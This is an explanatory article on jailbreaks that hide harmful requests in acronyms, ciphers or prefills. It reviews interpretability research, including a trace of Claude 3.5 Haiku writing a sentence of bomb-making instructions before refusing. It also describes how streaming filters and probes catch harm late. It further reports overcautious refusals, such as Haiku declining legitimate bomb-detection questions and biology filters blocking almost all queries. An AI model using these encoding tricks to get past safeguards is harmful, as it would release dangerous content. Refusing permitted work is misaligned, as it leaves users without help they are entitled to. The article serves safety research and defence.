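# Jailbreaks that exploit the delay between harmful output and its detection

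## How a language model writes, refuses and is filtered

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on these models, which their developers train to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway. Some jailbreaks hide the request in a code. The model may then start to answer and stop partway through, either because it changes course or because a filter cuts it off. The longer the answer runs before it stops, the more harmful text gets out.

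### Writing one token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns every token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the smaller models that researchers often study. Each layer adjusts the numbers, using what the model has computed for the earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

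The model computes p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), the probability of token x_t given all the tokens before it. Those earlier tokens include the prompt and whatever the model has already written, so each token of an answer becomes part of the input for the next one. Because the model cannot erase tokens, the first 39 tokens of an answer remain even if it changes course at token 40.

Researchers can partly see what happens inside a model's layers. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked the company's model, Claude, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found one pattern of activity for the fact that Dallas is in Texas, and another for the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin. When they swapped the Texas pattern for a California one, the answer changed to Sacramento. Researchers call a pattern a feature if they can tie it to a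 concept or function. Anthropic estimates that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

The same work showed that a model which writes one token at a time can still prepare further ahead. Features for possible rhyme words were already active before Claude began the second line of a rhyming couplet. Word order is therefore an unreliable guide to the order of the model's computations, which matters for working out when a model detects that a request is harmful.

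### Recognising harm and refusing

A language model has no particular habit of refusing requests after its initial training, so developers train it to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes the usual method, in which a model that has already learned from a very large body of text is trained further on human preferences and AI feedback until it refuses certain categories of prompt. This safety training teaches the model a tendency to refuse but doesn't guarantee that it will. In many models, the training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, a weakness known as shallow alignment.

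Evidence suggests that detecting harm and refusing are two separate events in a language model that usually, but not always, occur together. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined a model's internal activity at the last token of the user's instruction and at the end of the prompt, after the formatting markers that chat software adds. The study compared harmful instructions that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted with harmful instructions that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the instruction, the activity clustered by harmfulness, and a harmful instruction that the model went on to accept was still closer to the other harmful ones. A few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, the activity clustered by whether the model was about to refuse or accept.

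Clusters only show that two things differ, so Zhao and colleagues also intervened on the model's activity by adding a direction to it. A direction is the mean activity over harmful prompts minus the mean over harmless ones, at a chosen layer and token position. Adding it pushes the model towards whatever the direction encodes. The team took harmless instructions and appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to which the model should reply "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. A refusal might also begin with "No", but here "No" means that the request is fine. Adding the harmfulness direction flipped the reply from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the "No" in place, although it makes a model decline harmless requests. A model can therefore become more inclined to refuse without changing its judgement of whether a request is harmful.

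*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced the two directions through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The directions are closest around layer 12 and diverge in the late layers, from about layer 20 to layer 28. The paper also found that the model registers harmful content while writing it, even when it had failed to register the prompt as harmful. For two of the three jailbreaks examined, a strong refusal signal also appeared during the answer, but the model continued answering. Chua and colleagues interpret this signal as coming too late to redirect the answer, because the prompt has already committed the model to it.

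In this literature, "recognition" means that a model's internal activity or a filter's output represents the request or the answer as harmful, in a form that researchers can read out. The term does not imply awareness. Refusal is a separate step that can follow recognition immediately, many tokens later or never.

### Jailbreaks, encoded prompts and prefills

Wei and colleagues give the standard formal description of a jailbreak. An attacker takes a prompt P that the model should refuse and submits a modified version, P′. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P. They score each response as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. These labels apply to whole responses and do not record timing, so a response that breaks off after one harmful sentence could get the same label as one that runs to the end.

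In an encoded prompt, the reader has to decode the request, or a key word in it, to understand what is being asked. For example, a user might ask a model to take the first letters of "Tall Elms Absorb" and explain how to make the thing they spell, which is tea. A program that scans the prompt for the word "tea" won't find it. To answer, the model has to put the word together, either inside its layers or in the text it writes. Ciphers work in the same way, with more letters to convert. Tea is harmless, but Anthropic traced a case in which the acronym hid a dangerous word and its model Claude 3.5 Haiku began to answer before it refused.

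Prefill is another way to influence how an answer starts. Someone other than the model writes the opening of the answer, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's documentation page *Create a Message* gives a harmless example. The question is what the Greek name for the Sun is, with Sol, Helios and Sun as lettered options, and the developer starts the reply with "The best answer is (". The model's next token then has to be a letter for the sentence to make sense. Developers have used prefill to control the format of replies. Researchers can also use it to write the start of a harmful answer and see whether the model continues it. Some newer models no longer allow prefill. According to Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Fable 5.1, trying to prefill the reply returns an error, as it did on Claude Fable 5. People who run an open model on their own machines can still prefill it.

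### Filters around the model

Since safety training is unreliable, providers put separate filters around the model. These filters are usually classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, and are often smaller language models themselves. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, for example, runs both the prompt and the answer through a set of classification models. Anthropic describes classifiers as one of several safeguards, including access controls and safety training.

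A prompt filter reads the request before the model writes anything, so if it works, the model produces no harmful text. Encoded prompts are designed to get past this check. An answer filter reads what the model writes. It could wait for the complete answer, but chat services normally show text as the model produces it, so many need a streaming filter, which judges an answer while the model is still writing it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a streaming filter that scores the answer at every token. They trained it to predict, from the text so far, whether the full answer would be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the score passes a threshold. This can in principle happen before the model writes any harmful text.

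A filter that checks only the answer can miss harmful content if the prompt has set up a private code, because the answer may look innocent to anyone who hasn't read the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt that produced it. The classifier first assesses the prompt alone, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it. Batches make the checking easier to organise, but a harmful token at the start of a batch goes unchecked until the batch is complete.

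The same team also used probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity at one or more layers instead of the text. Probes need very little extra computation because the model has already produced this activity. They may also detect harm early, since Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that patterns corresponding roughly to "this seems harmful" can appear in Claude's activity before the model has formed a response.

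Once a filter raises an alarm, the provider has to decide how to respond. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, its documentation for the model released in June 2026, distinguishes a "prompt-stage" refusal, where a filter blocks the request before the model begins answering, from a "mid-stream" refusal, where the block comes after part of the answer. A block need not end the conversation. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a biology filter fires, the system passes the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. Early blocking can also be too broad. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and when it changed which queries were blocked in August 2026, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model in its tests.

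According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, software receives a streaming filter's block as a special stop reason, whereas a refusal the model writes itself arrives as ordinary text. Either one counts as a stop when measuring the length of a harmful answer.

### Counting the delay

Three positions are enough to describe how such an answer unfolds. The symbols below are a bookkeeping device and not standard notation in the field. Number the tokens of the answer 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give the tokens of the prompt zero or negative numbers. Then:

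- t_h is the position of the first harmful token.
- t_r is the position where the model or a filter recognises the harm.
- t_s is the position where the answer stops, that is, the first position at which a refusal or a cut-off takes the place of more harmful text.

The timing gap is the number of tokens from the first harmful one up to the stop, and it splits into two parts:

t_s − t_h = (t_r − t_h) + (t_s − t_r)

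The gap t_s − t_h is the sum of the delay in recognising, t_r − t_h, and the delay in acting, t_s − t_r. In an answer with t_h = 12, t_r = 15 and t_s = 40, the gap is 28 tokens, about one longish English sentence. Recognition takes 3 of those tokens and action takes 25, so a better detector would do little for this answer. Even instant recognition at token 12 would save only 3 tokens, provided that the stop also came 3 tokens earlier. If the stop still came at token 40, earlier recognition would save nothing, and the delay in acting would grow from 25 to 28 tokens.

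Recognition can also come before the first harmful token. In Zhao and colleagues' study, for example, the model registered some harmful instructions as harmful and accepted them anyway. If t_r is −5, a few tokens before the end of the prompt, and the other values stay the same, the delay in recognising becomes −17 tokens and the delay in acting becomes 45. The gap is still 28, but all of the harm now comes from a failure to act.

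The model and a filter may recognise the same harm at different points, so a value of t_r means little unless it is clear whose recognition it records. Choosing t_h requires judgement. With an encoded prompt, one person might count from the decoded word and another from the first usable instruction. If an answer never stops early, the gap runs to the final token. The tokens in a 28-token gap may not be equally harmful, since a sentence of vague preamble can be as long as a sentence of precise instructions.

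What the user sees can also differ from what the model writes. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any partial output after a mid-stream refusal. This works if the program hasn't displayed the text yet, but a user who has watched the answer appear has already read it. If the provider holds the answer back until it is complete, a late stop can still keep all of it from the user.

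While testing their filters, Sharma and colleagues found a failure caused entirely by a delay in acting on a flag. They had offered rewards to outside testers who could break the system. One report at first looked like a jailbreak that worked across all the test questions. The filter had flagged the harmful content, but an implementation error in the surrounding software let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

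## A traced example: Claude 3.5 Haiku and the hidden acronym

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a late refusal. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024. Their prompt contained a four-word phrase whose initials spell "bomb". It asked the model to put the initials together and explain how to make what they spelled, answering at once without reasoning first. The model wrote "BOMB" and one sentence of instructions, then began the next sentence with "However" and declined to go into detail.

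When the researchers asked for the same thing in plain words, the model refused from the first token. Its safety training therefore covered the request, and the disguise delayed the refusal by about a sentence. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know why the model didn't refuse immediately, why writing "BOMB" didn't stop it, and what changed at the end of the sentence.

### How an attribution graph works

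The study's main tool is the attribution graph, a diagram of the internal steps that led a model to produce a particular token. Individual neurons are poor units for this diagram because most respond to many unrelated things. The team therefore trained a second network to imitate part of Haiku's computation using 30 million features, very few of which are active at any one token. They worked out what a feature stood for by looking at the passages of text that activate it.

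Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out how to draw the graph. If a feature s helps to activate a later feature t, the graph has an arrow from s to t with the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is how active s is on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection from s to t. The weights of all the arrows into t add up to its total input, and t becomes active if that input passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, and t receives 0.7 from one feature and 0.6 from another. Neither input alone would activate t, but their total of 1.3 does.

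Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the parts that contribute little and group similar features by hand. With the default settings, about a tenth of the features and other nodes remain, and the graph explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour.

The imitation is imperfect, so the graphs also include error nodes, which stand for activity in the real model that the features failed to reproduce. Nobody can interpret these nodes or trace them back further. The graphs also give an incomplete account of attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. They show what information moved between two tokens, but not why attention took it from that earlier token. In a simple example from Ameisen and colleagues, a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the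 graph shows only that it did so because "Sally" appeared earlier.

A graph describes the imitation, so it only suggests what the real model might be doing. To test what it suggests, the researchers turn features up or down in Haiku itself and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. They chose their labels and groupings before running these tests. They estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases, including the jailbreak, are the successes.

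### How Haiku refuses a direct request

For comparison, the team first traced how Haiku refuses the plain question. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and other weapons. These combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for dangerous requests about weapons. Those activate a general group of features for harmful requests and refusals, and this group raises the probability of "I", the word Haiku very often uses to begin a refusal.

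The combining step matters because a topic can be dangerous in one request and harmless in another. In the same study, Haiku writes an advertisement for cleaning with either bleach or ammonia, but refuses when the request names both, since mixing them produces a toxic gas. When the researchers suppressed the features for that specific danger, the refusal features also became inactive and the model wrote the advertisement. When they suppressed only the general "harmful request" features, the model still had the information that the mixture was dangerous, but it stopped refusing and produced something closer to a public safety notice.

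Lindsey and colleagues suspect that a model learns many separate concepts of harm in its initial training, and that later training connects them to a general "harmful request" group. As support, they report finding very few refusal features when they built their feature sets from initial-training text alone. If they are right, a request has to activate one of the specific concepts, which in this jailbreak was making a bomb, before the general group can respond.

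### Spelling the word without representing it

Haiku's first token in the jailbreak was "BOMB". The graph for that token suggests that the model wrote the hidden word without first working it out, which would explain why it didn't refuse. One group of features responded to the first word of the phrase and the instruction to take initials, and raised the probability of outputs that begin with B. Other groups did the same for the remaining letters. Their contributions combined only at the output, where "BOMB" was the token that best fit all of them. Lindsey and colleagues found no earlier point at which the model represented the letters together as a word, so there was no such representation to activate the features for bombs.

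The model's spelling mistakes fit this account. It nearly always got the first three letters right, but about 10% of the time it produced something like "BOMBO", "BOMH" or "BOMOB". A model that had first retrieved the word "bomb" would be unlikely to misspell it, but one that adds up separate signals for individual letters could easily go wrong near the end. In the graph, one cluster of features associated with the letter B contributed nothing positive to the correct output, and the researchers connect this with the errors.

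It is harder to show that the word was absent than to show that something was present. When the team studied rhyming couplets in the same study, they found features for a planned rhyme in only about half of the poems. They couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned a rhyme in the other half or their 30 million features had failed to capture the plan. They could have missed a "bomb" feature here for the same reason, although that wouldn't explain the misspellings.

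Models don't always produce acronyms this way. Ameisen and colleagues traced a harmless example in which the model had to complete the initials of a made-up National Digital Analytics Group. Separate paths again ran from each word to its letter, but they met in a feature for writing "DAG" before reaching the output. A feature can promote a string of letters without representing the meaning of the word they spell, so a similar feature in the bomb case might not have triggered a refusal.

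### Why the written word was not enough

Once the model had written "BOMB", the word was part of its input and no longer needed decoding. The model still restated the request, writing "To make a bomb,". According to the graphs, these tokens came mostly from copying, ordinary grammar and features that respond to a request for instructions. Features for bombs and explosives were active by then, but they had no strong connection to a refusal.

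An attribution graph shows only active features, so it is poorly suited to explaining why something didn't happen. The researchers therefore looked for features related to harm or refusal and compared their activity with their activity in the direct request. They found two plausible candidates on the word "BOMB", at about 30% and 10% of their maximum activity in the direct request. Two more were active just before the answer began, but only at around 2%. Another responded to "make one" in the prompt, though it also responds, less strongly, to making other things.

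"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" hypothesizes that the model had both parts of the request but hadn't combined them. The direct question contains "make" and "bomb" close together, whereas in the jailbreak the instruction to explain how to make something was in the prompt and the word "bomb" first appeared in the answer. Attention would have had to combine the two, and apparently it did so only after the model had written them next to each other.

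To test this, the team activated a "make a bomb" feature at the word "BOMB", at ten times the level it reached a few tokens later. They also tried features that respond to bombs in general, over a range of strengths. The figures in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* give these results:

| Change at the word "BOMB" | Activity of "harmful request" features, relative to the direct request | Chance of "To" next | Chance of "I" next |
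|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 87% | negligible |
| "Make a bomb" feature at 10× | 70% | 2% | 85% |
| General "bomb" feature at 50× | 22% | 37% | 6% |

The specific feature made the model refuse immediately. The general one never raised the chance of an immediate refusal above 6%, at any strength. This counts against the simpler idea that the model only needed a stronger signal that the topic was bombs. The general feature still had some effect. In the sample the researchers show, the model wrote "To make a bomb," but then refused mid-sentence, earlier than it otherwise would have.

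Ten times the later level is a very strong intervention. The result shows that a "make a bomb" signal can cause a refusal at this point, but not that a signal of ordinary strength would have been enough. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because a few tokens later the signal was close to its ordinary strength and the model usually continued its answer.

### Recognition without refusal

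On the word "bomb" in "To make a bomb,", the two features for making a bomb were roughly 80% as active as they had been in the direct request. The graph for the next token also contains "harmful request" and refusal features, alongside features for giving instructions. By the definition used here, the model had recognised the request, but the chance that it would now write "I" and refuse was still only about 5%.

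When the researchers replaced one word of the phrase with another that had the same initial, the hidden word stayed the same, but the model became very likely to refuse at the same comma. The 5% chance of refusal therefore applies only to the original wording.

The model was more likely to back out one word later. After the opening verb of the instructions, it had a 56% chance of naming a particular material. But in about 30% of completions, it wrote something vague instead, such as "certain chemicals", and added that it would not give specifics. This looks like a way to refuse without abandoning the sentence, since a vague noun can complete the verb and a clause attached to the noun can carry the refusal.

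Once the model had named the first material, it no longer had that opportunity. Lindsey and colleagues manually checked the plausible alternatives at each position and found that the model almost always continued the list, usually with a probability above 99%, and that commas within the list made no difference.

The symbols from the previous section help to locate the delay. Suppose that every word and punctuation mark is one token, which is only roughly how models divide text. "BOMB" is then token 1, the second "bomb" is token 6, the first word of the instructions is token 8 and "However" is token 20. Taking recognition to occur at token 6, the timing gap divides as follows:

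- Counting harm from the decoded word (t_h = 1), the gap is 19 tokens, with 5 for recognising and 14 for acting.
- Counting harm from the first instruction (t_h = 8), the gap is 12 tokens, with −2 for recognising and 14 for acting.

The second count seems the better measure of what a reader could use. On that count, recognition came before any harmful text, so all the harmful text was due to the delay in acting. Even on the first count, the delay in acting accounts for most of the gap.

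### What changed at the end of the sentence

After the full stop, a refusal became likely. The most probable next word was "However", at 59%, followed by "But" and "I", at 12% each. In the graph, the "harmful request" features combined with "new sentence" features, which respond to full stops and similar breaks, to promote "However". The "harmful request" features received input from the features for making a bomb, which were responding to the model's own words.

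Another group of refusal features worked against "However" and favoured "I", the opening of a blunt refusal with no linking word. The model thus had two competing ways to refuse, and the one suited to changing direction partway through an answer was stronger.

Anthropic's summary for general readers describes a conflict between grammar and safety, in which features that favour coherent text push the model to finish a sentence it has begun, even after it has detected that it should refuse, and this pressure eases when the sentence ends. This would be a case of autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model to continue on the course its text has already taken. The near-certain continuations inside the list fit the description well. A version of the prompt that produced an answer without sentence breaks was somewhat more effective, which also fits.

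The team's direct test of the sentence boundary gave a more complicated result. They clamped the "new sentence" features to zero at the point where the refusal would normally begin, removing the model's internal signal of a break. In one version they froze attention, so that each token kept drawing on the same earlier tokens as in the original run, and in the other they let attention change in response to the clamping.

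When attention was frozen, the model still refused. The chance of "However" fell from 59% to 7%, and the chance of "I" rose from 12% to 81%, so the model skipped the linking word and declined outright. When attention was free to change, the model no longer refused. It had a 98% chance of writing "then" and went on to the next step of the instructions.

The two outcomes suggest that the "new sentence" features have two effects. They directly affect wording by favouring "However" over "I". They also seem to affect whether the model refuses at all, but through attention, because the refusal survived as long as the original attention pattern stayed in place. Perhaps the end of a sentence leads the model to attend to what it has written, which gives the harm signal more influence over the next word. Lindsey and colleagues don't test this, and their graphs can't show it because they take attention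 as given. They acknowledge that their account is missing the key mechanism.

The grammatical explanation is therefore incomplete. Grammar may well explain why the model doesn't stop in the middle of a list, but not how a full stop makes a refusal possible. Anyone hoping to shorten the delay would need to know that.

### Another spelling that made the model refuse more

A month later, Chen and Lindsey (2025) described in *Circuits Updates* a related prompt that the team had tested but left out of the paper. The prompt spelled the word directly in capital letters separated by spaces, with instructions to put them together and explain how to make one. Anthropic presents these updates as informal notes, like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

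Haiku refused this prompt immediately, as the researchers had expected. They had chosen it as a halfway point between the acronym and the plain question, assuming the model would refuse it for the same reason as the plain question, but a little less firmly. The graph contradicted this assumption. It contained features for "bomb" that led to "harmful request" features, but none specific to making a bomb, and the word "make" contributed very little.

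If "make" hardly mattered, replacing it with a harmless verb should change nothing. Chen and Lindsey therefore asked how to *detect* a bomb, using the same spaced letters, and the model refused that as well. It even replied that it did not give advice about creating explosives, which nobody had asked for. The spacing seems to have been responsible, as comparison with other wordings shows:

| How the prompt gave the word | Asked how to make one | Asked how to detect one |
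|---|---|---|
| In plain writing | Refused | Answered |
| As spaced letters | Refused | Refused |
| As the initials of a phrase | Began to answer, then refused | Answered |

Haiku also refused an otherwise ordinary question about detection when it contained spaced letters. The team confirmed from the model's outputs alone that Haiku was more likely to refuse with this spelling than with the plain question. They couldn't find the cause. One "bomb" feature seemed to promote several "harmful request" features, but it was even more active on the plain detection question, which the model answered. Tracing the "harmful request" features further back mostly led to error nodes.

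Chen and Lindsey speculate that the spaced letters resemble jailbreaks that Haiku was trained to refuse. They looked for direct evidence, such as a feature for disguised text that feeds the refusal, and found none. If they are right, the disguise itself triggered the refusal, and the acronym would have been a disguise that the model could decode but that its safety training hadn't covered, a problem known as mismatched generalisation. Either way, encoding a word doesn't reliably delay a refusal. Hiding "bomb" in an acronym delayed the refusal by a sentence, but spacing out its letters made the model refuse even legitimate questions.

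The follow-up also shows that momentum can favour refusal. In the mistaken reply about creating explosives, the model had already written "I do not provide", so the next words had to name a topic it would plausibly decline to discuss. The graph for the word "creating" shows the idea of a bomb combining with features for naming something harmful. On this reading, the model completed the refusal with a likely object, without going back to what the user had asked.

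Two interventions support that reading. When the researchers strongly suppressed the features for writing "bomb", the features for writing "making" fell to 1% of their original activity. The model then declined to help with identifying or detecting particular people or groups, which it normally refuses to do. When they suppressed the refusal features instead, the sentence continued with "bomb detection". That described the user's question correctly, but the model was then declining to discuss a topic it usually accepts.

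The model thus tends to finish what it has begun, whether or not the output is harmful. It completed a sentence of harmful instructions in the acronym answer and an unjustified refusal in the other. Weakening this tendency across the board could therefore make refusals less stable as well.

### How far the findings reach

All of this evidence comes from a few closely related prompts about one topic, given to one model. Changing a single word of the phrase altered where the model refused, so the percentages may not be typical of encoded prompts, or even of acronyms. The study shows that a model can recognise a harmful request in the middle of an answer and still continue, but not how often that happens. The model is also out of date, since Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Haiku on February 19, 2026, according to its *Model deprecations* page.

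The feature labels also call for some caution, because researchers assign them by looking at examples, and the argument depends on distinguishing features for bombs in general from features for making bombs. Chen and Lindsey found that the public examples for some features were misleading. One feature that appeared to be about making bombs was just as active on usernames containing "bomb", a question about slang and the bomb emoji. The team had labeled it using a different, internal set of examples, which gave a more accurate picture. Activating the features provides a partial check on the labels, since the "make a bomb" feature had a far larger effect on refusal than the general ones.

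Error nodes can hide even more on heavily disguised text. Ameisen and colleagues describe Haiku refusing a request for malicious software written in scrambled capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. They suggest that such text is too unlike the material they used to train the imitation. This makes encoded prompts harder to study, because they are unusual by design. The acronym may have been traceable partly because it consisted of ordinary words.

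Anthropic researchers have since made progress on attention. A layer's attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, score each earlier token and draw most heavily on those with the highest scores. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break each score into contributions from pairs of features:

score = Σ a(i) × b(j) × m(i, j) + terms for bias and error

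Here a(i) is the activity of feature i at the current token, b(j) is the activity of feature j at the earlier token, and m(i, j) measures how strongly that pair raises or lowers the head's attention to the earlier token. A large positive term means that feature i at the current token draws the head's attention to feature j at the earlier token.

The method fills the gap in the Aunt Sally example. At the second "Aunt", certain heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the feature marking "Sally" as such a name from those heads' calculations, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced common names for aunts instead. The paper also covers opposites, multiple-choice questions and checks on whether a statement is correct, but it does not return to the bomb prompt.

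A later study of Haiku comes closer to showing the missing step, because it shows refusal features acting through attention. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave the model 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added to each question a statement suggesting that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

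The model still distinguished the right answer internally in about 93% of cases, with a "correct answer" feature more active on the correct option than on the wrong one. But the heads that normally carry the correct option forward no longer attended to it reliably. Goel and colleagues traced much of the interference to a single feature, which is usually active when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. Its interaction with features for harmful phrases lowered the heads' attention scores. When the researchers suppressed this feature, accuracy recovered to 93%. Suppressing it only in some of the middle-layer heads worked equally well.

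So in this model a refusal feature can change an answer by changing which earlier text the model draws on. That makes it more plausible that attention also determines whether Haiku refuses after a full stop. But the multiple-choice task is quite different, because the harmful intent is clear from the start and the answer is a single letter, so the model has no half-written sentence to abandon. Nobody has yet shown which heads matter in the bomb answer, or what they attend to when the sentence ends.

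## Why an encoded request is not recognised at the start

Haiku began its answer because nothing in the acronym prompt had yet activated its features for making a bomb. In 2023, while testing GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, Wei and colleagues had proposed a general reason for such failures, which they called mismatched generalisation. A model's initial training covers far more text, and far more kinds of text, than its safety training, so the model learns abilities that the safety training doesn't cover. Their main example was Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Large models probably learn to read Base64 and follow instructions written in it during initial training, but they probably see few or no Base64 requests while learning to refuse.

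Wei and colleagues offered this as a plausible explanation. They could see only what the models wrote, so they couldn't check what the safety training had covered.

### Testing the explanation

In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly by controlling what a model learned. They taught Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to read a letter-substitution cipher, then gave it the same 100 harmful requests in plain English and in the cipher. They counted an answer as harmful only if two judge models both rated it at least 3 out of 5 for harm.

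| What the model had learned, or how it answered | Harmful requests answered, plain English | Harmful requests answered, cipher |
|---|---|---|
| No cipher training | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless cipher examples only | 1.7% | 40.3% |
| The same, plus refusals in plain English | 1.7% | 38.3% |
| The same, plus refusals in the cipher | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Harmless cipher examples only, with the request written out in plain English first | 2.3% | 14.3% |

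Before the cipher training, the model couldn't read the cipher, so it couldn't answer requests written in it. Afterwards it answered 40.3% of the harmful requests when they were in cipher, but still refused nearly all of them in plain English. More refusal training in plain English made almost no difference. The same training in cipher cut the figure to 8.3%, and the model's accuracy on ordinary cipher questions stayed about the same. The model had learned to read the cipher, but its refusals in plain English hadn't carried over to it, much as mismatched generalisation predicts.

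This model, though, learned to refuse first and to read the cipher later, whereas in the account Wei and colleagues gave, models learn Base64 first and refusal afterwards. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, studied a case closer to the one Wei and colleagues described. They followed one base model through the three stages of a published training recipe and measured its "harm gap", the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. The gap rose from 0.55 to 0.80 in plain text and from 0.20 to 0.46 in encoded text. The training therefore carried over to encoded text and raised the gap there by about as much as in plain text, but the gap for encoded requests was still 0.34 lower at the end, compared with 0.35 lower at the start.

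These results suggest that ordinary safety training can improve how models handle encoded requests but does not fully solve the problem, and that training on the encoding itself works much better. However, developers can only train on encodings they have thought of.

### Three places where decoding can happen

A model has to decode a request before it can recognise the harm in it. It can decode the request in its layers, in its answer or in written reasoning, and where it does this affects how soon it can recognise the harm.

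The first possibility is that the model decodes the request internally while reading the prompt. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on five ciphers, using a score on which 50% is guessing and 100% means the probe ranks every harmful case above every harmless one. When the model couldn't read the ciphers, the probes scored between about 57% and 67%. After the model learned to read them, the same probes scored between about 96% and 99% without being retrained. A harm signal can therefore appear once the model can decode the cipher. If the signal appears before the answer begins, recognition is not delayed.

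A model that decodes the request in its answer recognises it only after it has started writing, as Haiku did. That may still be early enough for it to refuse. In the last row of the table above, Li and colleagues had the model write out the whole request in plain English before responding, and the share of harmful requests it answered fell from 40.3% to 14.3%. With Gemma-7B, a small model from Google, the share fell from 49.3% to 20.7%, close to the 17.7% it answered when the requests were originally in plain English. The researchers attribute the drop to the written request reactivating the refusal behaviour that the model already has for plain text.

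Haiku also restated its request and usually went on to give the instructions, so restating a request doesn't guarantee a refusal. When restating the request does lead the model to refuse, it refuses before the reader has learned anything usable.

Some models write out their reasoning before the answer. A model that decodes the request in its reasoning can recognise it before answering, so reasoning may be a defence, but it doesn't guarantee recognition. Li and colleagues tested two commercial reasoning models at their default reasoning settings, with about 10,000 tokens of harmless cipher examples in the prompt. Gemini 3 Flash answered 11% of harmful requests in cipher and 1% in plain English. Claude 4 Sonnet answered 28% in cipher and none in plain English. The tests covered whole commercial systems, including any filters, so it isn't clear from the results where the decoding took place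 or whether the models recognised the harm in their reasoning.

### When the meaning forms after the check

A model can also decode a disguised word in its layers too late to trigger a refusal. Suppose a model has 32 layers and its refusals depend mainly on what it has computed by layer 12. If the word's meaning becomes clear only at layer 20, the check happens before the meaning is available. This resembles a software fault called time-of-check to time-of-use, in which a program confirms that a file is safe to open, but the file changes before the program opens it.

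Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Representation Hijacking* that context can give a harmless word a harmful meaning that forms only after the layer where refusal is easiest to control. As a rival explanation, they suggest that the word carries a mixture of both meanings, which is harmful enough for the model to act on but not harmful enough to trigger a refusal.

A delay between layers becomes a delay in tokens because information moves only upwards through the layers. In the example, a meaning that forms at layer 20 can affect only layers 21 to 32, at that token and at all later ones. However long the answer ran, the meaning would not reach the check at layer 12 until the model wrote out the decoded word. That word would then enter at the first layer as a new token and pass through layer 12. This would explain why writing the request out in plain English brings refusals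 back.

Real models are less tidy than this example. A model may also check for harm outside the layer where researchers can best control refusal, and some decoding happens before the late layers. Li and colleagues found that converting the letters depended heavily on early layers. When they switched off their cipher training in the first eight layers, the model's success at decoding fell from 85.3% to 2.3%. When they switched it off in any later group of eight, it stayed between 67.7% and 74.3%.

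Li and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in plain English, then applied them unchanged to the cipher. In layers 16 to 20, the probes scored about 99% on plain English and about 80% on the cipher. In the first eight layers, they scored about 50% on the cipher, no better than guessing. The team concludes that the harm signal appears later and is weaker in the cipher than in plain English. The results support "weaker" better than "later", because the team gives no early-layer score for plain English.

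The 80% is also well below the 96% to 99% in the Segment-Level Coherence study. The two teams used different probes and different training data, so the strength of the signal probably depends on how well the model has learned the cipher and on what the probe reads.

To test whether the weak signal mattered, Li and colleagues ran each harmful request in plain English and in cipher, then copied some of the early and middle activity from the plain-English run into the cipher run. The share of harmful requests the model answered fell from 52% to 2%. Evidently the model could still refuse, but the disguised request wasn't triggering a refusal. However, the copied activity carries the whole plain-English request as well as its harm signal, so the experiment can't show whether the signal in the cipher run arrives too late, is too weak, or both.

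If the signal is weak, a more sensitive check in the same layers could catch more requests, but if the meaning forms only in later layers, the check has to read those layers.

### Jailbreaks that leave the harm visible

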